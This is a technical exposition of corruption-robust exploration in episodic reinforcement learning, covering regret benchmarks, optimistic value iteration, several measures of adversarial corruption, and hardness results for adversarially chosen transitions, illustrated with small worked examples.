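# Corruption-robust exploration in episodic Markov decision processes

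## Episodic learning and how corruption is measured

Reinforcement learning studies algorithms that learn to act by trial and error. In each state, the learner takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to another state. At first it knows neither the rewards nor how its actions affect which state comes next. In the episodic version, the interaction is divided into short episodes of equal length, each of which begins afresh. Most of the classical theory assumes that the environment stays fixed across episodes, so the same action in the same state draws its reward and next state from the same probability distributions in every episode.

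Corruption-robust exploration relaxes that assumption. Most episodes still come from the fixed environment, but in some of them an adversary alters the rewards or the transitions between states, without telling the learner which episodes are affected. The usual examples are click fraud in online advertising and patients in a clinical trial who do not take the prescribed treatment. Neither case requires anyone to plan the corruption. The analysis assumes an adversary so that its guarantees hold for any form of corruption. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, proved the first such guarantee for problems where the learner must discover the transitions and the adversary can alter them. They built on work on the multi-armed bandit, the special case with a single state, where the learner repeatedly chooses among several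 actions.

Most results on this subject are theorems, so their meaning depends heavily on definitions. Two papers can both give a regret bound of √K + C over K episodes but define "regret" and "C" differently.

### States, values and regret

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of S states, A actions, a horizon H (the number of steps in an episode), a reward r(s, a) for each state and action, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state s′. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step unless stated otherwise.

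A small example with two steps, two actions and three states is enough for most purposes. The learner always begins in *start*, and at step 2 it is in either *good* or *poor*.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | left | 0 | good with probability 0.9, poor with 0.1 |
| start | right | 0 | good with probability 0.5, poor with 0.5 |
| good | left | 1 | end of episode |
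| good | right | 0.6 | end of episode |
| poor | left | 0.2 | end of episode |
| poor | right | 0 | end of episode |

A policy π names an action for every state and step; the example has eight deterministic ones. The value V^π_h(s) is the total reward that a learner in state s at step h can expect if it follows π to the end. Q^π_h(s, a) is the same quantity for a learner that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. A star marks the best achievable versions. Starting from V⋆_{H+1} = 0 and working backwards, the Bellman update produces them:

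Q⋆_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) V⋆_{h+1}(s′), and V⋆_h(s) = max_a Q⋆_h(s, a).

In the example the best value is 1 in *good* and 0.2 in *poor*. Going left at *start* is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and going right is worth 0.60. The best policy goes left everywhere.

A learner without the table sees only the states and rewards along its own path. To find out about an action it has to take it, and bad actions cost reward. Regret adds up that cost:

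Regret = Σ_{k=1}^{K} (V⋆ − V^{π_k}),

where π_k is the policy in episode k and V without a subscript is the value at the start of an episode. Going right at *start* forever, and left after that, costs 0.32 an episode, so the regret grows in proportion to K. If regret grows only like √K, the average loss per episode goes to zero.

### Optimistic value iteration

The standard way to get there is optimism: act on the highest value that the data still allow for each action. The model algorithm is upper confidence bound value iteration, or UCBVI, from Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. Before each episode it counts N(s, a), the visits so far to each state-action pair, and computes the average observed reward r̂ and the observed frequencies p̂ of next states. It then gives each pair a bonus to cover the possible error in those estimates,

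b(s, a) ≈ H √(L / N(s, a)), with L = ln(SAH²K/δ),

where δ is the failure probability that the user will tolerate. The factor H is there because an error about where an action leads is an error about everything the learner collects afterwards, which can be as much as H. Next comes the Bellman update, run backwards from the last step with the estimates in place of the truth and the bonus on top:

Q̄_h(s, a) = min{H, r̂(s, a) + Σ_{s′} p̂(s′ | s, a) V̄_{h+1}(s′) + b(s, a)}, and V̄_h(s) = max_a Q̄_h(s, a).

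For the whole episode the learner takes whichever action has the largest Q̄ in each state. Then it updates its counts and starts again.

In the example, with K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, L is about 15.4 and the bonus is about 7.8/√N. Suppose the learner has gone left from *start* 900 times and right 100 times. For simplicity, suppose also that its estimates are exactly right and the values at step 2 need no bonus. Left then scores 0.92 + 0.26 = 1.18 and right scores 0.60 + 0.78 = 1.38, so the learner goes right again, although right is worse. It keeps returning to right until the bonus no longer covers the shortfall of 0.32, which takes at most about 600 tries and loses about 190 in total expected reward.

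The proof that this works is short in outline. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give it by backward induction, for known rewards. At the end of the episode V̄ and V⋆ are both zero. If V̄ is at least V⋆ at step h + 1, then at step h, writing p·V for the expected next value and leaving aside the cap at H,

Q̄_h − Q⋆_h = b + p̂·V̄_{h+1} − p·V⋆_{h+1} ≥ b + (p̂ − p)·V⋆_{h+1} ≥ 0.

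The last inequality holds with high probability because b exceeds the chance error in an average of N samples. So V̄ never falls below V⋆, and an episode's regret is at most V̄ − V^{π_k}, the amount by which the learner overestimates its own policy's value. To bound that amount, the proof uses the simulation lemma, which expresses the difference between a policy's values in two MDPs as the sum, over the steps of the policy's path, of the differences in reward and in expected next value. Here those differences are on the order of the bonuses along the path, apart from lower-order corrections. Bonuses shrink like 1/√N, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N, so the total over all pairs and episodes is of order √(SAK), times factors of H.

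Azar and colleagues' exact bound for this bonus is 20 H^{3/2} L √(SAK), where L is a slightly different logarithm than before, plus a term that depends on K only through logarithms. A sharper bonus, built from the observed variance of next-step values, reduces the leading term to H√(SAK), which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Belomestny and colleagues note that the best possible rate is larger by a factor of √H if the transition probabilities may differ from step to step.

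Tampering affects one step of that proof, the claim that b exceeds the error in p̂. The bonus b covers the random error of N untampered samples but doesn't account for samples from another distribution.

### Five measures and one sequence of episodes

In the corruption model of Lykouris and colleagues, a fixed nominal MDP generates every uncorrupted episode. Before episode k, the learner commits to a policy, which may be randomised. The adversary then either leaves the episode alone or replaces the nominal MDP for that episode with another, M_k, which has the same states, actions and horizon but arbitrary rewards and transitions. The learner observes only its own trajectory, not the nominal MDP or which episodes the adversary corrupted.

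C_ep measures corruption as the number of corrupted episodes. It is easy to work with but crude, since an episode with one reward altered by 0.01 counts as much as an episode that is completely rewritten.

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure the magnitude of corruption, separately for rewards and transitions. For each step of an episode, they take the largest change in reward over all state-action pairs, then add these up over steps and episodes to get C_rew. They compute C_tr the same way from transition probabilities, measuring each change by the sum of the absolute changes over all next states. Moving probability 0.5 from one next state to another therefore counts as 1.

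A single number, C, comes from Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The Bellman operator 𝒯 turns a guess V about the values of next states into the implied values of actions: (𝒯V)(s, a) = r(s, a) + p(· | s, a)·V. Let 𝒯_k be the same operator for the corrupted MDP. The corruption in episode k is

c_k = H × the largest value of |(𝒯V − 𝒯_kV)(s, a)| over all s, a and V,

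and C is the sum of the c_k. Wei and colleagues scale rewards so that a step pays at most 1/H and a whole episode at most 1, and V accordingly ranges between 0 and 1. The factor H treats the worst single change as if it happened at every step. That is often pessimistic, but it has a useful consequence: by the simulation lemma, no policy's value moves by more than c_k in episode k. They also use a root-mean-square version, C_rms = √(K Σ c_k²).

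The table covers ten episodes of the example, with an adversary active in three of them. The reward and transition columns use the original rewards. The last column uses rewards divided by H = 2, as its definition requires.

| Episode | Alteration | Reward part | Transition part | c_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | left in *good* pays 0.5, not 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | left from *start* reaches *good* with probability 0.4, not 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
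| 9 | left in *good* pays 0, and left from *start* always leads to *poor* | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | C_ep = 3 | C_rew = 1.5 | C_tr = 2.8 | C = 3.3 |

In episode 2 the halved reward changes by 0.25, which the factor H doubles to 0.5. In episode 5 the worst guess V assigns *good* the value 1 and *poor* the value 0, so moving half the probability changes the result by 0.5, which H doubles to 1. Episode 9 has a reward change of 0.5 at one pair and a transition change of 0.9 at another. Only the larger is included in c_9, so C can leave out tampering that C_rew and C_tr include.

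C_rms for the sequence is √(10 × 4.49), about 6.7. It is never smaller than C. The two are equal when the corruption is even across episodes (ten episodes at 0.33 each would give 3.3 for both), and the gap grows as the adversary concentrates the corruption in fewer episodes. Wei and colleagues bound C_rms by √(CK), which is 5.7 here, below the actual value. Their bound holds as written when no c_k exceeds 1, but in an MDP c_k can be as large as 2H by their count, so the safe bound is √(2H·CK). The extra factor of √(2H) seldom matters in this literature, but the gap between C and √(CK) matters a good deal. If C is about √K, then C_rms can be as large as order K^{3/4}, and some of the efficient algorithms for linear MDPs, which use a vector of features instead of a table of states, have guarantees only in terms of C_rms.

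All of these quantities add up over episodes, so they are less useful when corruption is persistent. If one router in a network misbehaves in every episode, C is proportional to K and a regret bound of √K + C is vacuous. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) raise this objection in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* and instead study a fixed set of vulnerable steps. The adversary must still be limited in some way, because regret can grow exponentially with H if transitions are arbitrary in every episode.

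### What the adversary knows when it acts

A pre-action adversary fixes the episode's corruption before the learner makes its random choice. The adversary in Lykouris and colleagues' model is of this type. It knows the whole history and the probabilities in the learner's randomised policy, but not the outcome of the draw. A post-action adversary can choose the corruption after seeing the outcome. Chen and colleagues treat both types, calling them "non-cheated" and "cheated". Their cheated adversary can observe the learner's state and action at each step before deciding what to alter.

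Linear bandits give the clearest account of why an adversary benefits from seeing the action before corrupting the reward. These are single-state problems in which the reward is a linear function of a d-dimensional description of the action. Many algorithms for them divide each observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it, so that rarely chosen actions are not underweighted in the average. Suppose an action has probability 0.01. If a pre-action adversary shifts its reward by 1, that round's estimate shifts by 100 when the action is chosen and by 0 otherwise, which is 1 in expectation. A post-action adversary can wait until the action is chosen, so the same corruption always shifts the estimate by 100. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to guarantees against post-action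 adversaries, and overcomes it with estimates whose sensitivity to corruption does not depend on the inverse probabilities.

The timing of corruption and the way it is measured are two descriptions of the same thing. In *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) observe that a post-action adversary is equivalent to one that decides in advance how it would corrupt each possible action. Its budget counts only the corruption of the action the learner took, whereas a pre-action budget counts the largest corruption over all actions in each round. The best possible corruption term is of order √d times the pre-action budget, or d times the post-action budget. Only learners that randomise can benefit from the smaller factor, because an adversary that knows the history can predict a deterministic learner's action.

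UCBVI is deterministic in this sense, but the states the learner visits in an MDP still depend on chance, so waiting has some value even against UCBVI. In the example, a post-action adversary could save its budget for the one episode in ten when going left ends in *poor*.

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure for this case that counts only the state-action pairs the learner visited and takes the largest relative change in the probability of any next state. The change in episode 5 raises the probability of *poor* from 0.1 to 0.6, which is a relative change of 5, whereas C_tr for the same change was 1. If the learner had gone right from *start* in that episode, the same tampering would have added zero. Values of "C" from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking which pairs each paper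 counts and how.

### Regret on which environment

The regret defined above evaluates every policy on the nominal MDP. The learner's data may come from corrupted episodes, but its score does not. The alternative is to score each policy on the MDP it actually met, and compare it with the best policy for that MDP:

Σ_{k=1}^{K} (max_π V^{M_k,π} − V^{M_k,π_k}).

Lykouris and colleagues define regret this way and then switch to the nominal version, which changes the total by at most H × C_ep. In an uncorrupted episode, M_k is the nominal MDP, so the two terms are identical. In a corrupted episode, each term lies between 0 and H because every policy earns between 0 and H, so they differ by at most H.

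A term of that order is unavoidable under the actual-MDP benchmark. An example is an MDP made up of H separate bandit problems in a row, where the learner's actions do not affect the transitions. During the first C_ep episodes, the adversary sets every reward to zero except the reward for the action the learner is least likely to choose. A policy chosen with knowledge of M_k can collect nearly H in each of these episodes, while the learner mostly collects nothing.

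A less demanding benchmark is the single policy that did best over all the MDPs the learner faced. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023) use this benchmark in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, and put the difference between the resulting regret and nominal regret at order C_rew + C_tr. This again follows from the simulation lemma, which limits how much corruption can change the learner's value and the comparison policy's value. Regret against one fixed policy is called static regret, while regret against a benchmark that may change from episode to episode is called dynamic regret.

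The ten-episode sequence shows how the benchmarks differ. Suppose the learner already plays the best nominal policy, left everywhere. Its nominal regret is zero. Its regret against the best fixed policy is also zero, because no other policy does better over the ten episodes together. Its regret against the best policy for each episode is 0.09, 0.08 and 0.20 in the three corrupted episodes, or 0.37 in total, because it could not foresee the tampering. This total is well below the allowance of H × C_ep = 6.

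For guarantees that already contain a corruption term, the choice of benchmark mainly changes constants and powers of H. The choice matters more when the adversary corrupts only rewards. Nominal regret must then grow with C_rew in the worst case, whereas Jin and colleagues' bound on static regret, of order √K + C_tr, does not depend on C_rew.

The argument for H × C_ep holds only if M_k is fixed before the learner's draw. With a post-action adversary, the environment depends on what the learner did, so what another policy would have earned in the same episode is undefined unless one specifies how the adversary would respond to anything the learner might do. Nominal regret avoids this problem, and Chen and colleagues use it against both kinds of adversary.

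### Gaps between actions and between policies

Regret must grow as √K in the hardest environments, but it can grow as slowly as the logarithm of K when the best action is clearly best. In the UCBVI calculation, the learner stops choosing an action that is worse by some gap after about H²L/gap² tries. Each try adds that gap to the regret, so the total is about H²L/gap, which depends on K only through L. *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2019) proves bounds of this kind for a refined optimistic algorithm, with a method that extends to many others.

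Their gap for a state-action pair is V⋆_h(s) − Q⋆_h(s, a), the loss from taking a once and acting perfectly afterwards. If a state can occur at several steps, gap(s, a) is the smallest of these losses. Call a pair suboptimal if its action is never the best one in that state at any step, and optimal otherwise, and let gap_min be the smallest gap above zero. Lykouris and colleagues combine these into

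GapComplexity = Σ H/gap(s, a) over suboptimal pairs + H² × (number of optimal pairs)/gap_min.

In the example each state belongs to one step, so there is one gap per pair. Going right loses 0.32 in *start*, 0.4 in *good* and 0.2 in *poor*. The sum is 2 × (3.125 + 2.5 + 5) = 21.25 and the other term is 4 × 3/0.2 = 60, for a total of about 81. Most of the total comes from pairs where the learner takes the best action, which is a little odd, but Simchowitz and Jamieson proved that the optimistic algorithms of the time cannot avoid a similar term.

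Algorithms that compare whole policies lead to a different quantity, Δ, the difference in value between the best and second-best policies. In the example, the second-best policy goes left except in *poor*. It earns 0.90 and the best policy earns 0.92, so Δ = 0.02 and 1/Δ = 50. Wei and colleagues state that GapComplexity is at most 1/Δ, omitting factors of S, A and H. Those factors are why the GapComplexity of 81 can exceed 50 here.

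The two measures diverge when mistakes happen in states the learner seldom visits. Suppose going left from *start* leads to *poor* with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1. The second-best policy now makes a mistake in about one episode in a thousand, so Δ falls to 0.0002 and 1/Δ rises to 5,000. GapComplexity stays at about 80, because the wrong action in *poor* still lowers the expected reward by 0.2 whenever the learner gets there.

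## Why corrupted transitions are harder than corrupted rewards

If an adversary changes only the rewards between episodes, a learner can keep its regret against the best fixed policy to order √K, however the rewards are chosen. If the adversary can also choose the transitions freely, regret can stay proportional to K until K is exponential in H. Almost every step of the method behind the √K bound requires the transitions to stay the same, which shows where the difficulty comes from.

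### Arbitrary rewards, fixed transitions

*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) proved the √K guarantee for a learner that starts without knowing the transitions and sees only the rewards along its own path. The adversary picks a new reward function for every episode, so there are no nominal rewards, and the regret is static.

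The proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure q, where q(s, a) is the probability that the policy visits state s and takes action a there during an episode. The policy's value is the sum of q(s, a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. In the three-state example, the policy that goes left everywhere visits *start* with probability 1, *good* with probability 0.9 and *poor* with probability 0.1, so its value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, as before.

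Action probabilities describe the same policy less conveniently. A learner that goes left from *start* with probability x and left in *good* with probability y collects (0.5 + 0.4x)(0.6 + 0.4y) from *good*, a product of two unknowns, whereas the reward is linear in q. The frequencies at each step add up to 1, and the learner leaves every state as often as it enters it. These constraints are linear in q, with the transition probabilities as coefficients, so if the transitions are fixed, the possible q's form the same convex set in every episode. Over K episodes a policy earns q · (r_1 + … + r_K), so the best fixed policy is the best policy for the average reward.

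What remains is online linear optimisation: choose a point q_k from a fixed convex set, pay an amount linear in q_k, and repeat. The standard tool is online mirror descent. Writing ℓ = 1 − r for the loss and ℓ̂_k for an estimate of the loss in episode k, the learner's next choice is the q that minimises

η q · ℓ̂_k + D(q ‖ q_k),

where D is relative entropy, a measure of how far q has moved from q_k. The first term favours pairs with low loss and the second keeps the step small, so an adversary that reverses the rewards in the next episode gains little from the learner's last move. Without the constraints, the solution would multiply each q_k(s, a) by exp(−η ℓ̂_k(s, a)). The regret of this procedure on the estimated losses is at most

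H log(XA)/η + η Σ_k Σ_{s,a} q_k(s, a) ℓ̂_k(s, a)²,

where X is the number of states counted over all steps (at most HS).

The learner needs a loss estimate for every state-action pair, including those it did not visit. Importance weighting, as in linear bandits, divides each observed loss by the probability of visiting that pair and assigns zero to every pair not visited. With exact weights, the estimate is correct on average, the second term of the bound is at most ηXAK in expectation, and the best η gives regret of order √(HXAK), up to a logarithmic factor.

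Exact weights require the true visit probabilities q(s, a), which depend on the unknown transitions. Jin and colleagues keep a confidence set of all transition functions close enough to the observed frequencies, and divide by u(s, a), the largest visit probability under any function in the set. The estimated loss is then too low on average, by the factor q/u, which draws the learner towards pairs it knows poorly. This is optimism again, applied through the weights instead of a bonus. An earlier algorithm by Rosenberg and Mansour divided by a plain estimate of the visit probability, which could be too high or too low, and its regret was of order K^{3/4}.

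The confidence set shrinks as visits accumulate, and its width contributes total regret of order HX√(AK), which is also the final bound. This is larger than the √(HXAK) regret that mirror descent incurs from the changing rewards, so most of the regret bound comes from learning the fixed transitions.

*B²OMD* (Zhang, 2026) reduced the regret bound to H√(XAK) up to logarithms, which matches a known lower bound. The hard cases behind that lower bound use the same losses in every episode and differ only in their transitions. To leading order, arbitrary rewards therefore add no regret beyond what unknown transitions already cause. The paper's main device is an artificial loss for each state-action pair, equal to an estimate of the next state's expected value minus the current state's value. These terms cancel in expectation along any path, so they don't affect the comparison between policies,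 but they turn an error in the transitions into a product of two small errors. The cancellation also requires fixed transitions.

### Rewards that are mostly stochastic

The √K rate is pessimistic if most rewards come from one distribution and the adversary alters only a few. Jin, Huang and Luo (2021) gave an algorithm for unknown transitions that handles both stochastic and adversarial rewards without being told which it faces. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, obtain such a guarantee from policy optimisation, which adjusts the action probabilities state by state instead of optimising over all visit frequencies at once. For a learner that sees only its own path, the bound is of order

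U + √(U C_rew), with U = H⁴X²A log²K / gap_min.

When only the rewards are corrupted, static regret R is at most U + √(2U C_rew), where U is the bound without corruption. To derive this, let N be the expected number of suboptimal actions the learner takes. R is at least about gap_min · N − 2C_rew, since each such action loses at least gap_min in nominal reward and corruption can offset at most 2C_rew of the total loss. The algorithm's analysis also gives roughly R ≤ √(U · gap_min · N). Eliminating N leaves R² ≤ U(R + 2C_rew), which implies the bound. Corruption of order √K therefore adds only order K^{1/4} to static regret. Nominal regret can be larger by up to 2C_rew.

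In the three-state example with K = 10,000, U is about 122,000 with constants left out, while the total reward cannot exceed 20,000. The algorithm's worst-case bound, roughly √(H⁴X²AK) or 1,700 here, also holds and is the useful one until K is very large.

A learner can also try to repair the rewards before using them. In Maity and Mitra (2026), *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, an adversary replaces each reward, with probability ε, with an arbitrary number. The setting is a single endless run with discounted rewards, and a fixed policy collects the data, so there is no exploration problem. For each state-action pair, the learner keeps all past rewards, averages them after discarding extreme values, and rejects averages outside a plausible range. After T steps, the error in the estimated values is of order 1/√T + √ε, and a matching lower bound shows that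 an error of order √ε is unavoidable. In simulations on small environments such as FrozenLake and Taxi, ordinary Q-learning made large errors, while the robust version settled close to the correct values. Maity and Mitra leave corrupted transitions to future work. Their filter would not carry over directly, because it detects corrupted rewards by their extreme values, and a false next state looks like any other state.

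### What changes when the transitions change

The size of the damage is easy to calculate in a chain with two states and H = 20 steps. The learner starts in *on*, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and normally stays there, so the value is 20. The other state, *off*, gives no reward, and the learner can never leave it.

| Tampering | Value lost |
|---|---|
| The first reward falls by 0.05 | 0.05 |
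| Every reward falls by 0.05 | 1.00 |
| A 0.05 chance of falling to *off* after the first step | 0.95 |
| A 0.05 chance of falling to *off* after every step | 7.17 |

An error of ε in one transition can reduce the expected return by up to ε(H − 1), because it affects what the learner collects for the rest of the episode. In the last row, the learner is still *on* at step h with probability 0.95^{h−1}, and these probabilities add up to 12.83. In general, the simulation lemma shows that a transition error is multiplied by the difference in value between the next states.

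A factor of H doesn't grow with K, though, so a guarantee could include it. The effect on the learner's data is more serious. If the adversary falsifies the first reward on the chain, the other 19 observations are still accurate, but if it sends the learner to *off* after the first step, the learner can't observe *on* again in that episode.

An adversary that corrupts transitions can also choose which states the learner visits. Suppose the learner's policy reaches some state in one episode out of 1,000, so that 10,000 clean episodes yield about ten observations there. If a pre-action adversary corrupts ten more episodes and can alter only rewards, it will falsify 0.01 observations in that state on average. If it can alter transitions, it can send the learner there in all ten episodes and falsify ten observations. Half of the learner's observations of the state are then false, although the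 adversary corrupted only about one episode in a thousand. This matters little for the current policy, which rarely reaches the state, but the learner will misjudge any policy that would reach it often.

Corrupted transitions cause a separate problem for mirror descent. Schlisselberg and colleagues point out that a fixed policy then has different visit frequencies q in every episode, so the benchmark is no longer a single point, and the convex set that the learner optimises over also changes.

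Averaging the transitions across episodes doesn't solve the problem, because the averaged model can mispredict how often the learner succeeds. Suppose that in half of the episodes *start* leads to state u, from which the learner always wins a prize, while v leads to nothing. In the other half, *start* leads to v, from which the learner always wins, while u leads to nothing. The learner wins in every episode. In the averaged model, it reaches u or v with probability 0.5 each and wins from either with probability 0.5, so its predicted success rate is only 0.5. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) traces the corruption term in earlier regret bounds to this mismatch.

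The importance weights fail for a related reason. Suppose the learner estimates from past data that it will visit a state-action pair with probability 0.9, and the adversary cuts the true probability to 0.09 for one episode. The learner still divides by about 0.9, so its loss estimate is on average a tenth of the true loss. If the adversary instead raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.5, the estimate is about fifty times too high. The learner can't correct for either change, because one trajectory gives almost no information about that episode's transition probabilities.

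The learner knows the probabilities of its own actions, so it can divide the loss of a whole trajectory by the product of those probabilities and get a correct estimate whatever the transitions were. But with two actions, 20 steps and uniformly random play, that product is 2^{−20}, so each loss is multiplied by about a million.

### When the adversary may choose any transitions

The hardness results prove that corrupted transitions are harder to handle than corrupted rewards, and they distinguish computational from information-theoretic difficulty. The size of those weights alone does not prove this, because other estimators might do better.

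*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) studies a learner that is told the full transitions and losses after every episode. The learner can therefore score every policy on every past episode and play good ones with exponentially higher probability, which gives regret of order √(H³SK log A). But there are A^{HS} deterministic policies to score, and the paper gives evidence, by a reduction from learning parities with noise, that no fast method exists.

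In the parity problem, a learner sees strings of n bits, each with a label. The label usually equals the parity of the bits in a hidden set of positions (whether the number of ones there is odd). The problem becomes an MDP if each bit gets one step and the state records the running parity. At step i the learner chooses to include or skip bit i. The adversary encodes the string in the transitions, so that "include" flips the state if the bit is 1 and leaves it alone if the bit is 0. The final step gives a reward of 1 if the state matches the label. The learner commits to its policy without knowing the string, so a policy that ignores the running parity amounts to a choice of positions, and its average reward is the fraction of labels that choice predicts correctly. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) uses the same correspondence for games, with the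 opponent's moves in place of the changing transitions.

Researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm learns parities with noise. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) reports that the best known method for the harder version with arbitrary labels takes time 2^{O(n/log n)}. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) uses a more standard assumption than the hardness of parities and shows that the problem is NP-hard at a horizon of only 3. Both reductions use deterministic transitions, so the hardness does not come from randomness in the environment.

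Unlimited computing power removes that obstacle, but *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) identifies another that remains for a learner that sees only its own path. The construction works like a combination lock, with a secret sequence of H actions that is the same in every episode. Each step has one live state and one dead state. From a live state, the secret action leads to the next live state, and any other action leads to a dead state. From a dead state, every action leads to another dead state. Only the final reward depends on whether the learner is still live.

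If the transitions were fixed, the learner could map this lock in 80 episodes. With 20 steps, two states per step and two actions, there are at most 80 state-action pairs, and trying each one once reveals where it leads. The adversary prevents this by tossing a coin at every step of every episode to decide which of the two states is live. The states the learner sees are then random whatever it does, so they don't reveal whether an action was right. The learner can learn only from the final reward, which depends on the whole action sequence. It therefore faces a bandit with 2^H arms, and its regret is at least of order min{√(2^H K), K}. For 20 steps, it needs about a million episodes before it can do much better than guessing.

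Schlisselberg and colleagues extended the construction to any number of states and actions and identified which missing information is responsible. They bound regret against the best Markov policy, one whose action depends only on the current state and step.

| Rewards revealed after the episode | Transitions revealed after the episode | Order of regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| all | all | √(H³SK) |
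| on the learner's path | all | between √(H³SAK) and √(H³S²AK) |
| on the learner's path | only the path itself | √(A^H SK) |
| all | only the path itself | at least √(A^{H−1}SK) |

The exponential dependence appears exactly when the learner doesn't find out what the transitions were, whereas hiding the rewards adds at most a factor of about √(SA).

### Policies that remember the episode

With fixed transitions, some Markov policy is always optimal. With changing transitions, a policy that also depends on earlier states can do better, because those states may reveal which transitions are in effect. Wang and colleagues give a five-episode example that alternates between two transition functions. The last decision is always made in the same state, but the right action depends on the transition function. A Markov policy must use one action there and is wrong in two of the five episodes, while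 a policy that uses an earlier state can choose correctly in all five.

Against this stronger benchmark, they show that the best achievable regret is of order min{K, √((SA)^H K)}, up to logarithms, with S states at each step. Their algorithm weights whole trajectories by the learner's own action probabilities, as described above. It then chooses the policy that minimizes the estimated total loss so far plus an entropy penalty, which stops the policy from changing too abruptly. For the lower bound, they fix a secret policy that may depend on the history. They draw each episode's transitions at random from a family in which one trajectory of the secret policy leads to a good final state and a wrong action along the way sends the learner to random states. The learner has to find the right action separately for a number of histories that is exponential in H.

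This is the first guarantee of regret sublinear in K when transitions are fully adversarial and the learner observes them only along its own path, but it is informative only when K is very large. With ten states per step, ten actions and five steps, (SA)^H is 10^10, and the bound is worse than the trivial one until K exceeds ten billion. For the Markov benchmark, the threshold would be about a million episodes.

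Part of the difficulty comes from the benchmark, which is the best policy chosen in hindsight. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) describes a one-state game in which an opponent picks a random bit at each step and the learner is rewarded only for matching the last one. No learner can win more than half the time on average. But if the number of episodes K is less than 2^{H−2}, the opening bits are expected to be unique in at least three quarters of the episodes, and a policy chosen afterwards can use them to identify the last bit. The regret is therefore at least K/4, even though the learner missed nothing it could have learned. This objection does not apply to the combination lock, because its secret sequence is a real pattern that a luckier learner would have found.

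Tian and colleagues avoid exponential dependence on the horizon by lowering the benchmark to the minimax value, the most that a player could guarantee against the worst opponent, and get regret of order K^{2/3}. Schlisselberg and colleagues keep the best fixed policy as the benchmark and restrict where the adversary can act. If the adversary controls only Λ consecutive steps, and the learner knows which, regret against Markov policies is of order H√(S³A^{Λ+1}K). Their algorithm tracks the probability of reaching each state given what happened at the vulnerable steps, which the adversary can't change. The exponent therefore depends on the number of vulnerable steps rather than the whole horizon.

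### Why C_tr has to appear in the bound

The remaining option is to limit the total amount of tampering. The lock shows why regret must then grow with that amount. Suppose that in the nominal MDP every action leads to each of the next two states with probability 0.5, and the last transition leads to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0. Every policy then has value 0.5. In some episodes the adversary installs the lock, so that the full secret sequence leads to the state with reward 1. This changes each transition from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) or (0, 1), which adds 1 per step to C_tr, or H per episode. A budget of C_tr therefore allows C_tr/H lock episodes.

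If fewer than about 2^{H−1} episodes are corrupted, the learner will probably not find the secret action sequence, and it loses at least half of the reward available in those episodes. The policy that plays the sequence collects all of that reward and does as well as any other policy in the remaining episodes. Static regret is therefore at least of order C_tr/H, even though the adversary corrupts only transitions. If the adversary used the same budget to corrupt rewards instead, static regret would stay at √K.

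A bound that is polynomial in H has to contain C_tr, at least until K is exponentially large. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues prove a √K + C_tr bound, so a linear term is enough.

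## Exploration bonuses widened for a known amount of corruption

The simplest way to make corruption add to the √K term in the regret, rather than multiply it, is to give the learner the number of episodes the adversary may corrupt and enlarge its bonuses accordingly. With its usual bonuses, an optimistic learner can fail after only on the order of log K corrupted episodes.

### How a few corrupted episodes defeat optimism

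Suppose a problem has one state and one step, and the action *good* always gives a reward of 0.9 while *bad* always gives 0.5. UCBVI with K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 has L = 12.9, so an action it has tried N times gets a bonus of √(12.9/N). Without corruption, the learner takes *bad* at most 81 times and loses at most about 32 in total reward.

Now suppose the adversary sets the reward to zero whenever the learner tries *good*. UCBVI is deterministic, so even a pre-action adversary can predict when that will happen. After n tries, *good* has an average of 0 and a score of √(12.9/n), while *bad* has a score of 0.5 plus its own bonus. The learner returns to *good* only when the score of *bad* falls below that of *good*, which takes longer each time.

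| Tries of *good* so far, all corrupted | Score of *good* | Tries of *bad* before the next try of *good* |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.996 | 52 |
| 20 | 0.803 | 140 |
| 30 | 0.656 | 532 |
| 40 | 0.568 | 2,800 |
| 45 | 0.535 | 10,298 |
| 52 | 0.498 | never |

The last column counts from the start of the run. Over 10,000 episodes, the learner tries *good* 45 times and *bad* 9,955 times, and loses about 3,980. The adversary corrupts 45 episodes, 30 of them in the first 500.

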